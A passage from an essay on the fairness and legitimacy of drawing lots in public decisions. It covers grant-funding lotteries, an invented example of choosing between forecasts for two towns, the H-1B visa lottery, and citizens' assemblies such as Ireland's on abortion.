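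The first example is a strong objection, since the loser would surely want another toss on learning about the coin. The second is weaker, because the official did wrong even though his plan failed, and the loser could reasonably demand a draw run by somebody else. Matt Cavanagh had already argued that equal chances and the absence of prejudice can each exist without the other, and that the absence of prejudice is what makes a lottery just. A funder need not choose between them if it tests its equipment and lets other people watch.

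One reason to hold the draw in public is that a list of winners looks the same whether someone drew them honestly or chose them. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, argues that fair treatment exists only in the intentions of the person allocating the good and leaves no trace in the result. The Swiss capsules and the Volkswagen Foundation's drum give outsiders something to check. A column of random numbers in a spreadsheet may be just as fair, but applicants have to take the funder's word for it.

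### What the losers are told

At a Volkswagen Foundation conference in December 2022, researchers who study peer review objected that funding without a reasoned judgement risks becoming arbitrary. A reader of Times Higher Education complained that a lottery makes a mockery of applicants' hard work. Both objections assume that a funder owes rejected applicants a reason, and that drawing lots lets it avoid that duty.

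The objection succeeds if the funder could have found a good reason and didn't look for one. The German teaching fund turned away more than 5,000 eligible people without reviewing what they proposed, and could tell them only that the draw had saved them work. The objection is much less convincing against a draw among proposals that a panel has discussed and can't separate, because a panel that insists on giving a reason will have to seize on some minor flaw. In 1987 the political theorist Jon Elster argued in the Tanner Lectures that people often refuse to use lotteries because they don't like to admit uncertainty, and so prefer "the rituals of reason" to accepting reason's limits. A panel seems to do this when it debates the same good application for the fifth time.

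An applicant who loses the draw can be told truthfully that the proposal was good enough, but there wasn't money for all such proposals and it wasn't drawn. This justifies the procedure, though not the particular result. Swiss law entitles applicants to a reasoned written decision, and the SNSF tells them in its letters if there was a draw. In an interview with the University of Groningen, the SNSF said this creates a third category, "approved but not funded", between success and rejection. Shah says British researchers find it easier to tell their departments that they passed the quality test and lost the draw, although the evidence is anecdotal. New Zealand's applicants will find it harder to learn from a rejection, because under the council's 2026 rules they will receive no feedback from the reviewers.

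Laboratory evidence suggests that people accept a bad result more readily from a fair draw. In 2005 Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels published experiments that included a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to share some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Players were more willing to accept a small share if an unbiased random draw had assigned it than if the other player had chosen it. A biased draw didn't have the same effect. But the stakes were modest, and a fair draw may do less to reconcile a scientist to losing a laboratory.

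In *Decisions by coin toss* (2010), Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen asked people about dilemmas in which no argument favoured either option. Many participants agreed that neither option was better but still opposed tossing a coin. The aversion was especially strong in matters of life and death, even among people who thought that both patients should have the same chance of being saved. People disliked an actual coin toss more than the abstract idea of a random choice, and were more willing to accept a toss if it prevented favouritism. Keren and Teigen suggest that a coin toss seems to conflict with the belief that a responsible person decides by weighing arguments.

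Funders draw lots for small grants after experts have assessed the applications, and some prefer to call this "partial randomization". In New Zealand, support for a draw was 63% for Explorer Grants and 40% for other grants, most of which are larger.

### Fairness and the right to decide

Here, a decision is legitimate if whoever made it had the right to make it, whether or not it treated the claimants fairly. If a cleaner at a funder's office put the numbers of the tied proposals in a bowl and drew a winner without cheating, the draw would be as fair as the official one, but it would not commit the funder to anything, because the cleaner had no right to decide. A foundation that spends its founder's money may have the right to fund the founder's friends, but an applicant with a better proposal could still call that unfair.

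A lottery can be fair to people whose claims are equal, but it can't give anyone the right to decide. Elster points out that somebody must first choose to use a lottery, and asks who makes that choice and how. In Switzerland the answer is fairly clear. The SNSF awards grants on behalf of the government and must use unbiased evaluators, and applicants can appeal against its decisions to the Federal Administrative Court. The Federal Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that a decision by lot must be transparent and credible. The presiding board of the SNSF's research council then approved draws for all SNSF schemes from 2021.

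People with authority also make the decisions that surround a draw, including how much money is available and who may enter. In New Zealand, the Health Research Council also gives final approval to the drawn list, and its 2026 guidelines allow it to consider government priorities and the balance of its investments when it decides on funding. The council could use this power to remove a winner it disliked, though nothing suggests that it has. Stone warns in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that a lottery can sanitize only the stages of a decision that come before anyone knows the result, which is a problem too for bodies whose members are chosen by lot, since someone can bribe the members after the draw.

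Public bodies usually have a duty to be fair, so one that rigged a draw would be exceeding its powers as well as acting unfairly. Consent may also help make a lottery fair. Explorer Grant applicants read about the draw before they applied and could have taken their idea elsewhere, so those who lost have less ground for complaint than people entered in a lottery without being asked. Depositors or voters would be entered without being asked if a forecaster chose by lot among forecasts that affected their future.

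## Two towns and one industry: drawing lots among futures

Researchers enter a grant lottery individually, but a forecast can determine the prospects of whole towns, which differ in size and whose residents never applied. An invented example shows what drawing lots among forecasts would mean for such towns.

A new industry will settle in either Eastport, which has 60,000 residents, or Westport, which has 40,000. The firms like both towns equally but want to be near one another, so each will go where it expects the others to go. A trusted forecaster is about to predict which town the industry will choose, and the firms will go to whichever town the forecaster names. Every resident of that town will gain the same amount, and nobody in the other town will gain anything. If the forecaster publishes nothing, Eastport has a 70% chance of getting the industry. Suppose that the firms would follow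 the forecast even if they knew it was chosen by lot, although the laboratory bank runs give reason to doubt this in large groups.

### Five options

| What the forecaster does | Chance for each Eastport resident | Chance for each Westport resident | Average number who gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | 70% | 30% | 54,000 |
| Holds an equal lottery | 50% | 50% | 50,000 |
| Holds a lottery weighted by population | 60% | 40% | 52,000 |
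| Always names the larger town | 100% | 0% | 60,000 |
| Names whichever town comes first in the alphabet | 100% | 0% | 60,000 |

If q is Eastport's chance of winning, the average number who gain is

60,000q + 40,000(1 − q) = 40,000 + 20,000q

Each percentage point that moves from Westport to Eastport therefore adds 200 people. A forecaster who cares only about this number will always name Eastport.

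The alphabetical rule does as well as naming the larger town only because Eastport comes first in the alphabet. The reverse rule would pick Westport and benefit 40,000 people. Someone who adopts either rule for many pairs of towns like these, without knowing their names, can expect 50,000 people to gain on average, the same as with a coin toss. But the people of Westport can work out from a map that the alphabetical rule gives them no chance.

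Silence gives a better average than both lotteries here, but only by luck. If an old rumour favoured Westport, so that silence gave Eastport a 30% chance, the average under silence would be 46,000.

A lottery benefits fewer people on average than always naming the larger town, and the loss depends on how unequal the towns are. If the larger town has a share s of the population, a lottery weighted by population benefits an average share of s² + (1 − s)². The loss is 8% of the population in this example and at most 12.5%, when the towns split 75 to 25. With an equal lottery, the loss can approach half the population, and it is 45% when the towns split 95 to 5.

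### Copying the odds of silence

By drawing lots among forecasts, a forecaster can keep each outcome as likely as it would have been without an announcement, which always publishing the same figure would do only by luck. If the forecaster gives Eastport a 70% chance in the draw and Westport 30%, each town is as likely to win as it would have been without a forecast, which is neutrality of effect in its first sense, and the forecast still comes true. The newspaper could do the same for its bank by publishing 10% with probability 7/8 and 90% with probability 1/8, which keeps the chance of a run at 20%, since 7/8 × 10% + 1/8 × 90% = 20%.

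There seems to be no good reason to do this for the bank. One time in eight, the newspaper would make a run probable when it could have avoided doing so, only to keep the odds unchanged. There is also little reason to preserve Eastport's 70%, since it may rest on a rumour or a minister's passing remark. Copying the baseline makes most sense for a forecaster who has no authority to change the odds but whose silence would do damage, for example by leaving the firms waiting a year for one another.

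### Counting futures or counting people

The equal lottery gives each town an even chance when the forecaster lists two possible futures, one for each town. But if Eastport has two suitable sites, one on each side of its river, its council could persuade the forecaster to list them separately. There would then be three futures with equal chances, and Eastport's chance of winning would rise from a half to two thirds, even though nobody had moved house and no firm had changed its plans. Westport could respond by listing three sites, which would give it three chances in five.

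This is an old problem with the principle of indifference, which tells people to treat outcomes as equally likely when they have no idea which is more likely. Henning notes that people can divide the possibilities in different ways and get incompatible sets of equal probabilities. Shkurko, in *Social Randomization*, wants to make random choice a default in public affairs, but warns that a draw may not be fair if one party controls the list of options.

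A large public lottery has already had this problem. The American H-1B visa lets employers hire foreign graduates for skilled work, and when demand exceeds the annual cap, the government draws lots. Until 2024, each employer's registration was a separate entry, so a worker registered by four employers had four entries. In the draw for fiscal year 2024, the government selected about a quarter of eligible registrations, which gave a worker with one entry roughly a 25% chance and a worker with four roughly 68%. Some of these workers had several job offers, but the government also suspected gaming. USCIS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), a rule from the immigration agency that runs the draw, changed the process so that each worker enters once, however many employers register them.

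According to official figures in WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics*, H-1B lottery registrations for workers who were registered more than once rose from 28,125 for fiscal year 2021 to 408,891 for 2024, more than half of the eligible total. After the lottery began selecting by worker instead of by registration, they fell to 47,314 for 2025 and 7,828 for 2026. Employers evidently respond to how a lottery counts entries, and a town council probably would too.

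The agency corrected its draw by counting people, and the forecaster can do the same. The claims belong to the 100,000 residents, not to sites or futures, and the number of residents stays the same however many sites Eastport lists.

### How much should numbers count?

Philosophers have debated a similar question since 1977, when John Taurek argued that a rescuer who can save only one of two groups should toss a coin, whatever their sizes. He thought that automatically saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for each person. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, sets out the main replies. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon objected that Taurek's coin toss stays the same if one more person joins either group, as though that person didn't matter. But the rule of saving the larger group has a similar fault. If 10,000 people moved to Westport, a coin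 toss would still give the town a 50% chance, and a forecaster who always names the larger town would still name Eastport. Only the lottery weighted by population would raise Westport's chance, from 40% to about 45%.

Jens Timmermann proposed drawing one person and saving that person's whole group. For the towns, this means drawing one name from a list of all 100,000 residents and announcing the town where that person lives. Everyone has the same chance of being drawn, and Eastport wins 60% of the time.

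Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) give another argument for the same odds in *Fair mixing*, which studies public decisions in which each person likes some options and dislikes the rest. One of their principles is that if a tenth of the people want exactly the same things, they should get an outcome they like at least a tenth of the time. Eastport must therefore have at least a 60% chance and Westport at least 40%, so the odds have to be 60 to 40. They also describe an egalitarian rule, which raises the lowest individual chance as far as possible. Here it gives 50 to 50, because it counts 60,000 people who agree as one person. Their argument is most convincing for small decisions that people make often, such as when a club should meet. For rare decisions with high stakes, they say that a single outcome is normally best and a lottery is second best.

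Adams objects that weighted lotteries can also fail to respect people equally. John can save either one person on a rock in the sea or two people on another rock. He draws lots with odds of one to two, and the person on the first rock wins. On his way there he notices a third person on the second rock, so he draws again with odds of one to three, and the second rock wins. Then he notices one more person on each rock. There are now two people on the first rock and four on the second, so the odds in the first draw were right. If all that matters is having the right odds, John should honour that draw and turn back to the first rock. But one extra person on each rock can't be a good reason to switch.

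Timmermann's version avoids this problem. The people John hadn't seen had no chance of being drawn, so he must draw again each time. A forecaster has an easier remedy. Before the draw, they can fix the list of residents and say which errors would cancel the result.

In *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007), Iwao Hirose argues, much as Henning does in reply to Broome, that a rescuer should distribute the good of being saved, not chances of it. On this view, the forecaster could respect the people of Westport without giving them a 40% chance. Saunders replies in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* that neither Hirose nor Scanlon has shown weighted lotteries to be unfair. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the weights must be proportional. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka describe weighted lotteries as a balance between comparative fairness, which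 concerns how people fare relative to one another, and absolute fairness, which favours satisfying more claims. They ask how strongly the odds should depend on the number of people in each group. Weighting the towns by the square of their populations would give Eastport a 69% chance and benefit about 53,800 people on average. Proportional weights are easier to defend to the public because every resident counts equally.

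### Letting one resident decide

Not everyone in Eastport will want the industry, since some may dread the lorries. Random dictatorship takes account of this. Everyone writes down the future they prefer, and an official draws one ballot at random to settle the outcome. If 5,000 people in Eastport would rather see the industry go to Westport, and everyone in Westport wants it, Eastport's chance falls to 55%. The official should collect all the ballots before drawing, so that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe.

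The method gives people no reason to lie. A ballot has an effect only if the official draws it, and then it settles the matter, so each person does best by naming their real favourite. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite a result, which economists credit to Hugo Sonnenschein, that random dictatorships are the only methods that never reward lying and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. (The result matters when there are at least three options, since with two an ordinary majority vote also has both properties.) Random dictatorship also solves the problem of Eastport's two sites, because listing them separately may divide Eastport's ballots but doesn't give the town any more of them.

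The main weakness of random dictatorship is that it ignores everything except first choices. Suppose the industry could also settle at Midport, halfway between the towns, where every resident of both would gain 80% as much as if it settled in their own town. Midport is everyone's second choice, so it never wins, even though the average gain would be 80% there and only 52% under the lottery.

Aziz and colleagues describe a variant that can find such compromises. Each person lists all the futures they would be content with, and their share of the odds goes to whichever of these has the most support overall. If everyone lists Midport, it is certain to win. But this depends on people dividing the options only into good and bad, and a resident who much prefers Eastport may leave Midport off the list.

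Voters who have no preference between some options cause another difficulty. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) describes the usual remedy, which is to put all the voters in random order and let each in turn narrow the list to their favourites among the remaining options. If several options are left at the end, another draw decides. As the title suggests, no way of extending random dictatorship to these voters keeps all its advantages.

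### Futures on a sliding scale

When the possible futures form a continuous range, a forecaster can give them equal chances in different ways, none more correct than the others. Suppose the firms would fill a square industrial estate of whatever size the forecaster announced, from 1 to 3 kilometres along each side. If the forecaster draws the length at random, with equal chances along the whole range, the sides will be shorter than 2 kilometres half the time. If the forecaster draws the area the same way, from 1 to 9 square kilometres, the sides will be that short only three-eighths of the time.

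The forecaster could avoid the problem by drawing one resident at random and announcing the size that person prefers, because each resident, rather than each size, would have an equal chance. But a range of sizes also includes moderate ones, so the forecaster could instead announce the size that half the residents think too small and half think too large. Many people would prefer that to a draw that might pick an extreme.

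### Removing the bad futures first

If the newspaper tosses a coin between its 10% and 90% forecasts of a bank run, the chance of a run is 50%. An equal lottery among all three correct forecasts makes it about 53%. Both are far worse than publishing no forecast, and no weighting of the lottery can do as well as printing 10%. The newspaper must therefore remove the worse forecasts before it draws lots. For this bank, only the 10% forecast remains, so there is no need for a lottery.

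Screening brings back the value judgements that the lottery was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to decide that a bank run is bad. Few people would dispute that decision, but the test used to justify it matters in other cases. If the test is which future brings the greatest total gain, the forecaster must also remove Westport, because 20,000 fewer people would gain there, and screening becomes another way of always choosing the best outcome. If the forecaster removes only futures that almost everyone affected thinks worse than some other available future, that excludes the 90% forecast but keeps both towns. This second test suits a lottery better, but it still involves judgement, because somebody has to decide who counts as affected and whether a few speculators who want the run can block its removal.

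Even the second test can miss something if the forecaster applies it to one future at a time. Suppose five villages of equal size would benefit from different sites as follows.

| Site | Villages that gain |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 5 |
| B | 1 and 3 |
| C | 2 and 4 |
| D | 3 and 4 |

No site benefits all the villages that another site does plus at least one more, so there is no obvious reason to remove any of them. An equal lottery among all four gives villages 1 to 4 a 50% chance each and village 5 a 25% chance. But a coin toss between A and D gives all five villages a 50% chance, which is better for village 5 and no worse for the others. Aziz and colleagues show that this problem can't arise with fewer than four options or fewer than five people, so it can't arise for the two towns. With a longer list of futures, the forecaster should compare lotteries as well as single outcomes.

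### A draw that outsiders can check

California's election law shows how to run a public draw. The state sets the order of candidates' names on the ballot by drawing the letters of the alphabet. California Elections Code's *Section 13112* (2015) requires each letter to go on a slip in an opaque capsule, and the capsules must be identical in weight, colour, size, shape and texture. Officials must shake the container vigorously and take the capsules out one at a time. According to LegalFix's *Section 13112*, they must also hold the draw in public, tell the news media at least ten days beforehand, and invite the chair of each qualified party. The California Secretary of State explains that the law fixes the date as the 82nd day before the election, so officials can't wait for a convenient moment. Reporters watched the draw for the June 2026 primary online.

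The forecaster could roll two ten-sided dice of different colours, one for the tens and one for the units, with 00 to 59 meaning Eastport and 60 to 99 meaning Westport. A coin needs more care than people think, because *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (2023) reports that in 350,757 flips, coins landed slightly more often on the side that had faced up at the start. Heads and tails came out even only because the starting side was random too.

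Good equipment doesn't stop an organiser who dislikes the result from drawing again and publishing only the second attempt. To rule this out, the forecaster has to publish beforehand the list of futures, the reasons for leaving others out, the weights, and the time of the only draw. This would do little harm in the case of the towns beyond encouraging some land speculation, but a notice like this about a bank could start a run. The forecaster could then put the rules in a sealed document and publish only its digital fingerprint, a short code that anyone can later recompute to check that the text hasn't changed. This prevents cheating, but it means depositors can't object to the rules before the draw.

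An honest draw may not satisfy the people who lose it. In a study of thousands of participants, Young (2025), *Losing a coin toss makes it feel less fair*, found that people judged a toss less fair when they lost. Witnesses and published rules may reassure people with no stake in the result more than they reassure people in Westport.

### Who could authorise it

A newspaper could run a perfect draw and still have no right to decide where an industry goes. A regional government that both towns elect would have a much better claim, especially if it passed the rules before anyone knew which industry was coming. The two town councils could also agree to a draw, though residents who oppose it would have to accept their councils' right to agree for them.

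The visa lottery shows how such authority can work and how far it reaches. Congress set the cap, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes USCIS, set the rules of the draw under powers from Congress, after receiving 1,315 public comments on a wider set of proposals. For fiscal year 2027, the department replaced the equal lottery with a weighted one, in which a worker gets one to four entries depending on how the job's wage compares with others in the same occupation and area. According to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Homeland Security Weighted Selection Process for H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions*, the stated purpose is to encourage employers to offer higher wages or more skilled jobs. SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap* reports that only 17.7% of the registrations selected were in the lowest wage category. Registrations also fell by 38.5% that year, so part of the change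 may come from who applied.

These weights serve an economic policy and don't reflect the strength of each worker's claim. A government may be entitled to pursue such a policy, but a forecaster is not. A forecaster who weights the towns by their tax revenue, or by how much a new industry would help the governing party, is also making policy, even if the draw itself is conducted properly.

Legal authority may not be enough to make people accept the result. Keren and Teigen cite a Swiss survey from the 1990s about where to store nuclear waste, in which only 26% of respondents found a lottery acceptable. They preferred negotiation, a decision that needed parliament's approval, or even a panel of foreign experts. Nuclear waste is a burden and a new industry is a benefit, so the figure may not apply to the two towns, but the survey is about the closest real evidence available. In one of Keren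 and Teigen's own experiments, two doctors had to choose which patient to save. In the basic version, 23% of participants chose a coin toss, compared with 48% when the doctors firmly disagreed. Residents may likewise accept a draw more readily after negotiations have failed.

### When drawing lots is the better choice

Where one body can tax both towns, naming Eastport and sharing the gains is better than any lottery. If each resident of the winning town gains 100 pounds, Eastport's success produces 6 million pounds, or 60 pounds for each of the 100,000 residents of the two towns. Under the lottery weighted by population, the expected gain is 60 pounds for each Eastport resident and 40 for each Westport resident. Sharing therefore gives Eastport the same amount without the risk and gives Westport more. Even if a sixth of the money went on administration, everyone would still receive 50 pounds,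 the expected gain under an equal lottery. Lotteries are for gains that cannot be shared in this way, such as a short walk to work or a lively high street.

Choosing the best outcome is also better than a lottery when people agree about what is best, as nearly everyone does about the bank, or when one future is better by a wide margin. In the invented example, Eastport is better because everyone gains equally. If each person in Westport gained more than one and a half times as much as each person in Eastport, perhaps because Westport is poorer, Westport would have the larger total gain. A forecaster who can't measure the gains that precisely doesn't know which town is best, so drawing lots is more honest than making a confident guess.

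A fixed rule is cheaper to run than a draw and harder to tamper with on the day. It works well if the people who write it can't tell whom it will favour, but a regional office with only two towns usually can. Heitzig's rule of reporting a set of answers wouldn't help much here, because firms couldn't use "either town may win" to decide where to go. For a series of decisions, Henning suggests combining a rule with a draw. If the towns compete for ten similar industries and the forecaster tosses a coin for each, there is about one chance in nine that one town will win at least eight. The forecaster could instead toss a coin once to decide which town goes first and then alternate, so that each wins five. Landowners would know the later winners in advance, but neither town could complain about a run of bad luck.

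If nobody has authorised a forecaster to choose, silence is better, unless people already rely on the forecasts or would read something into their absence. If people do rely on the forecasts, the forecaster needs a rule for choosing and should ask a body with authority over both towns to set it.

Shkurko's general default of drawing lots is therefore too broad for forecasts. A lottery is justified when at least two forecasts would come true even if everyone knew about the draw, each is better for a substantial group of people, nobody can share out the gains, and a body with authority over everyone affected has approved the list and the weights. Eastport and Westport could meet all these conditions, and the draw should then be 60 to 40. The case of the newspaper and the bank does not meet the second condition, and the editors should print 10%.

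## Citizens' assemblies: drawing lots for who decides

The forecaster could draw lots among the residents instead of between Eastport and Westport, and let the people drawn choose which town to name or write the rule for choosing. Picking people by lot for public office or an assembly is called sortition. Random dictatorship also draws a person by lot, but only to find out what that person already wants. An assembly's members hear evidence and argue before they vote, so they may change their minds.

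### From Athens to Vancouver

Classical Athens drew lots to fill its juries and many of its ten-member administrative boards. Aristotle regarded elections as aristocratic and lots as democratic. Renaissance Venice chose its head of state, the doge, through alternating rounds of voting and drawing lots, which made it hard for any faction to control the result. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone write in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, a report on a 2012 workshop in Dublin, that this system lasted five hundred years. Elections later replaced selection by lot almost everywhere, although English-speaking countries kept the jury.

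The first big assembly of the modern era met in Vancouver in 2004, as Pope recounts in *Why isn't everyone doing this?* It proposed a new voting system for British Columbia, which then fell short in a referendum. Campaigners now speak of about 1,000 assemblies worldwide, but Pope calls that number a guess. In most assemblies, members listen to experts, discuss the issue at length and vote on recommendations to a government or parliament.

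### Ireland's assembly on abortion

In 1983 Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It committed the state to defending "the right to life of the unborn", with due regard to the mother's equal right to life (Carolan, 2017, *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly*). In 2016 parliament asked a citizens' assembly what to do about the amendment.

Mary Laffoy, the judge who chaired the assembly, described its work in evidence published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2017). Parliament had asked for 99 members of the public, chosen at random but broadly matching the census in age, gender, social class and region. The polling company Red C set detailed quotas and recruited people to fill them. Over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017, the members heard from 25 experts, 17 campaigning and professional groups, and six women whom the law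 had affected. The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions. Laffoy chose the speakers with the help of an expert group and took requests from the members.

| Proposal | Members in favour |
|---|---|
| Not to keep the article in full | 87% |
| To replace or amend it | 56% |
| To replace it with a power for parliament to legislate on abortion | 57% |
| To allow abortion after rape | 89% |
| To allow abortion for socioeconomic reasons | 72% |
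| To allow abortion without restriction as to reasons | 64% |

The first vote was 79 to 12, according to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*. The 13% who wanted to keep the article unchanged came close to the 16% in a newspaper poll that March. The narrower votes could have gone differently with other members. If the public would have split evenly after the same five weekends, a random group of 90 would produce a majority of 57% or more about one time in ten.

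These votes were not binding. A parliamentary committee reviewed them and concluded in December 2017 that the article should be removed, according to the Oireachtas. The government then called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters backed the change.

Policy Exchange's *Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), a critical report from a British think tank, argues that assemblies are poor predictors of the popular votes that follow them. Ireland's abortion vote is a single counterexample. A mismatch between an assembly and a later vote is hard to interpret, because the members may have differed from the public from the start or may have learned something the public hadn't.

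### What sortition is good at

The most popular argument for sortition is descriptive representation, the idea that an assembly should resemble the population in miniature. Delannoi and colleagues say that this requires a large assembly, ideally of several hundred people, drawn from everyone it is meant to represent. Letting people refuse makes the assembly less representative, and most people do refuse. Lever (2023), in *Random Selection, Democracy and Citizen Expertise*, puts the share who agree to serve at just under 4% for the larger assemblies and 15% on average. France called or texted about 255,000 people to fill the 150 seats of its climate convention, Grist reports. Quotas can correct imbalances in age and region, but the people who agree are still likely to be more confident or more interested in politics than those who refuse.

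Sortition also makes it harder for powerful interests to capture a public body. Nobody can campaign for a seat or buy one for a friend, and lobbyists don't know whom to court until after the draw. From then on the members are as open to bribes and threats as anyone else, so Delannoi and colleagues say they should take office immediately and either be isolated or have their contacts monitored.

Delannoi and colleagues consider this protection more important than descriptive representation, so they think sortition works best for choosing "impartial guardians". These guardians would protect the political process, for example by writing and enforcing ethics rules for legislators, instead of making policy. This seems right, because a guardian mainly needs to be independent of the people it supervises, and a draw can provide that even if the members don't perfectly represent the population. Such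 guardians could also be useful for supervising influential forecasters, who know which side each announcement would help.

### Should an assembly have the last word?

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would go much further and replace elected legislatures. He argues that voters know too little about policy to monitor their representatives, so representatives are not really accountable and powerful interests capture them. His alternative, lottocracy, is a network of single-issue legislatures. As Scott describes it in *Ensuring Fair Value*, each would draw its members by lot from districts of equal population for three-year terms and replace a third of them every year. Members would learn from experts and then pass laws. Scott adds that a draw is fairer because it gives everyone a real chance of holding office, while elections favour candidates with money and connections.

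Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, also wants assemblies to have real power. Interviewed by Chwalisz in *Politics Without Politicians*, she says that purely advisory assemblies are too weak and let governments create the illusion of sharing power. President Macron promised to take the French climate convention's proposals to regulation, parliament or a referendum. By one count, his government rejected 53% of them and watered down or modified another 37%. Chwalisz cites a later review that found the vast majority had become law in some form, so the success rate depends on when one counts and how much of a proposal has to survive. Landemore's best example of binding power is in Michigan, where 13 ordinary voters (four Republicans, four Democrats and five independents) drew the state's new electoral maps, a job that suits people with no seat to protect.

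The main objection is that people outside an assembly never authorised its members to decide for them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that outsiders can't know whether the members share their values and aims, especially after the members change their minds, so obeying them would be blind deference. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she also compares the idea that members are "citizen-representatives" to the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. In *The Lottocratic Mentality*, Lafont and Urbinati extend the criticism to the thinking behind lottocracy, which they believe is changing how people understand political equality and representation.

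Lever argues that a tiny chance of being drawn is a poor substitute for a vote, because an election gives everyone a part in choosing who governs. People who can't vote legislators out also have less reason to follow what they do, so lottocracy could worsen the problem of ignorant voters that Guerrero raises. Lever also argues that an assembly's members can claim to represent the public only as a group, by saying, in Stone's words, that "we are indistinguishable from you". If they split 52 to 47, that claim gives an outsider no reason to side with the 52. Elected members split too, but each can point to the people who voted for them.

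These objections are convincing against abolishing elections, but weaker against an assembly that voters or their representatives set up for a particular task, because people can authorise a procedure without choosing who carries it out, as they do with juries. Michigan changed its constitution to create its commission, and Ireland's parliament and voters kept the final say. Accountability is harder to provide, because an assembly can publish its reasons but voters can't remove a member who didn't read the papers. Still, nobody elected the editors who choose between forecasts of a bank run either, so giving that choice to an assembly wouldn't take power away from voters.

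### Do other people accept the result?

In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) showed 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland pairs of hypothetical assemblies and asked which they preferred. People were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose an assembly if its decisions were binding than if it only advised elected officials. They were 5.7 points more likely to choose one that included politicians. They also preferred large assemblies and clear majorities. These effects are modest, and people rated assemblies in general 4.85 out of 7 as a way to involve citizens. But even among people who distrusted politicians and trusted their fellow citizens, Goldberg and colleagues found no real desire for assemblies with binding powers.

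A better test of acceptance is how people react when they lose. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the state should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week. Each then read about a hypothetical decision that went against their view. The researchers randomly varied whether a citizens' assembly had taken part, what it had recommended, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision. Participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision from 0 to 10. When parliament decided alone, the averages were about 4.8 for fairness and 5.6 for acceptance.

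| Change in the process | Effect on fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly advised, and the final decision followed its advice | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly advised, and the final decision went against its advice | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| A referendum decided instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

An assembly helps losers accept a decision, but only if somebody acts on its advice, and a referendum helps about twice as much. The real effects could be smaller, because losing a real industry to the next town is much harder than reading about an imaginary policy.

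Pure random selection may not be the most popular way to fill an assembly. *Is sortition the ideal?* (2026) reports two British experiments on climate assemblies. Some participants read about an assembly chosen entirely at random, and others about one that reserved half its seats for the people most affected by climate change or climate policy, such as young people or energy workers. The researchers expected the reserved seats to seem less fair, but participants considered the assembly that had them more legitimate. An assembly on the two towns might therefore reserve seats for the unemployed. But somebody would have to decide who counts as most affected, and could use that power to fill the assembly with allies.

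Support for assemblies also depends partly on what people expect to get from them. Pilet et al. (2020) surveyed Western Europeans and found that support rose when people learned that their fellow citizens shared their opinions on some issues. Support was also higher among people with less education and those hostile to elites. Residents of Westport know that they are outnumbered, so they may be harder to win over.

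### An assembly that picks the forecast

Suppose the forecaster draws 99 people at random from the 100,000 residents of the two towns, 60% of whom live in Eastport, and each votes for their own town. Eastport then wins about 98% of the time. If the forecaster also uses quotas for each town, as Ireland did for its regions, Eastport always wins. Every resident has the same chance of a seat, but majority voting leaves Westport with almost no chance of getting the industry.

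An assembly is therefore worth the trouble only if its members do more than vote for their own side. They could decide that Westport needs the jobs more, or that both towns would do nearly as well from a site halfway between them. They could also conclude that the claims are about equal and hold a lottery. A lottery between futures can't replace this reasoning, because somebody has to do it before setting the odds.

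But the members must see the candidate forecasts to choose among them, and any of those forecasts would come true if the firms believed it. A member on the losing side could tell a reporter that the forecaster is about to name Westport. If the firms believe the report, they will start moving there, and the official announcement may come too late to keep the leak from deciding the outcome.

A larger assembly represents people better but is more likely to leak. The table assumes that everyone votes for their own town and that each member has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others.

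| People drawn | Chance that Eastport wins | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 11 | 75% | 10% |
| 99 | 98% | 63% |
| 301 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The organisers could isolate the members until the announcement, as courts sometimes do with juries. That is feasible for a weekend, but the Irish assembly met over five months, and its members went home between sessions. Isolation would also make the assembly much less credible. Laffoy defended the Irish recommendations by pointing to evidence, submissions and transcripts that anybody could read, but an assembly choosing a forecast would have to keep its papers secret until it had finished. If the forecast were about a bank, even news of the meeting could start a run, unless the assembly met on fixed dates whether or not any bank was in trouble.

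Delay is just as serious a problem. Laffoy's team began organising in August 2016, and the members voted on abortion the following April. Firms choosing a site might wait eight months, but decisions during an epidemic or a bank run are needed much sooner.

The members would also have to rely on the forecaster to tell them what each announcement would do. Suppose the newspaper tells an assembly that forecasts of 60% and 90% would each come true, but doesn't mention that 10% would too. The members will sensibly choose 60%, and the bank will face six times the risk it needed to. They won't be able to tell from the result that an option was left out.

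Real assemblies have a milder version of this problem. Landemore, who helped run the French assembly on the end of life, quotes a former member who complained of having "so little control over the proceedings", including the choice of experts. In response, the organisers of a Connecticut assembly on property taxes planned to give up their votes partway through and let the members choose the experts. An assembly on forecasts could similarly hire rival forecasters to estimate the response function separately. But if the forecasters disagreed, the members would have to judge a technical dispute with poor data, and their experience of living in Eastport or Westport wouldn't help them much.

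### An assembly that writes the rule

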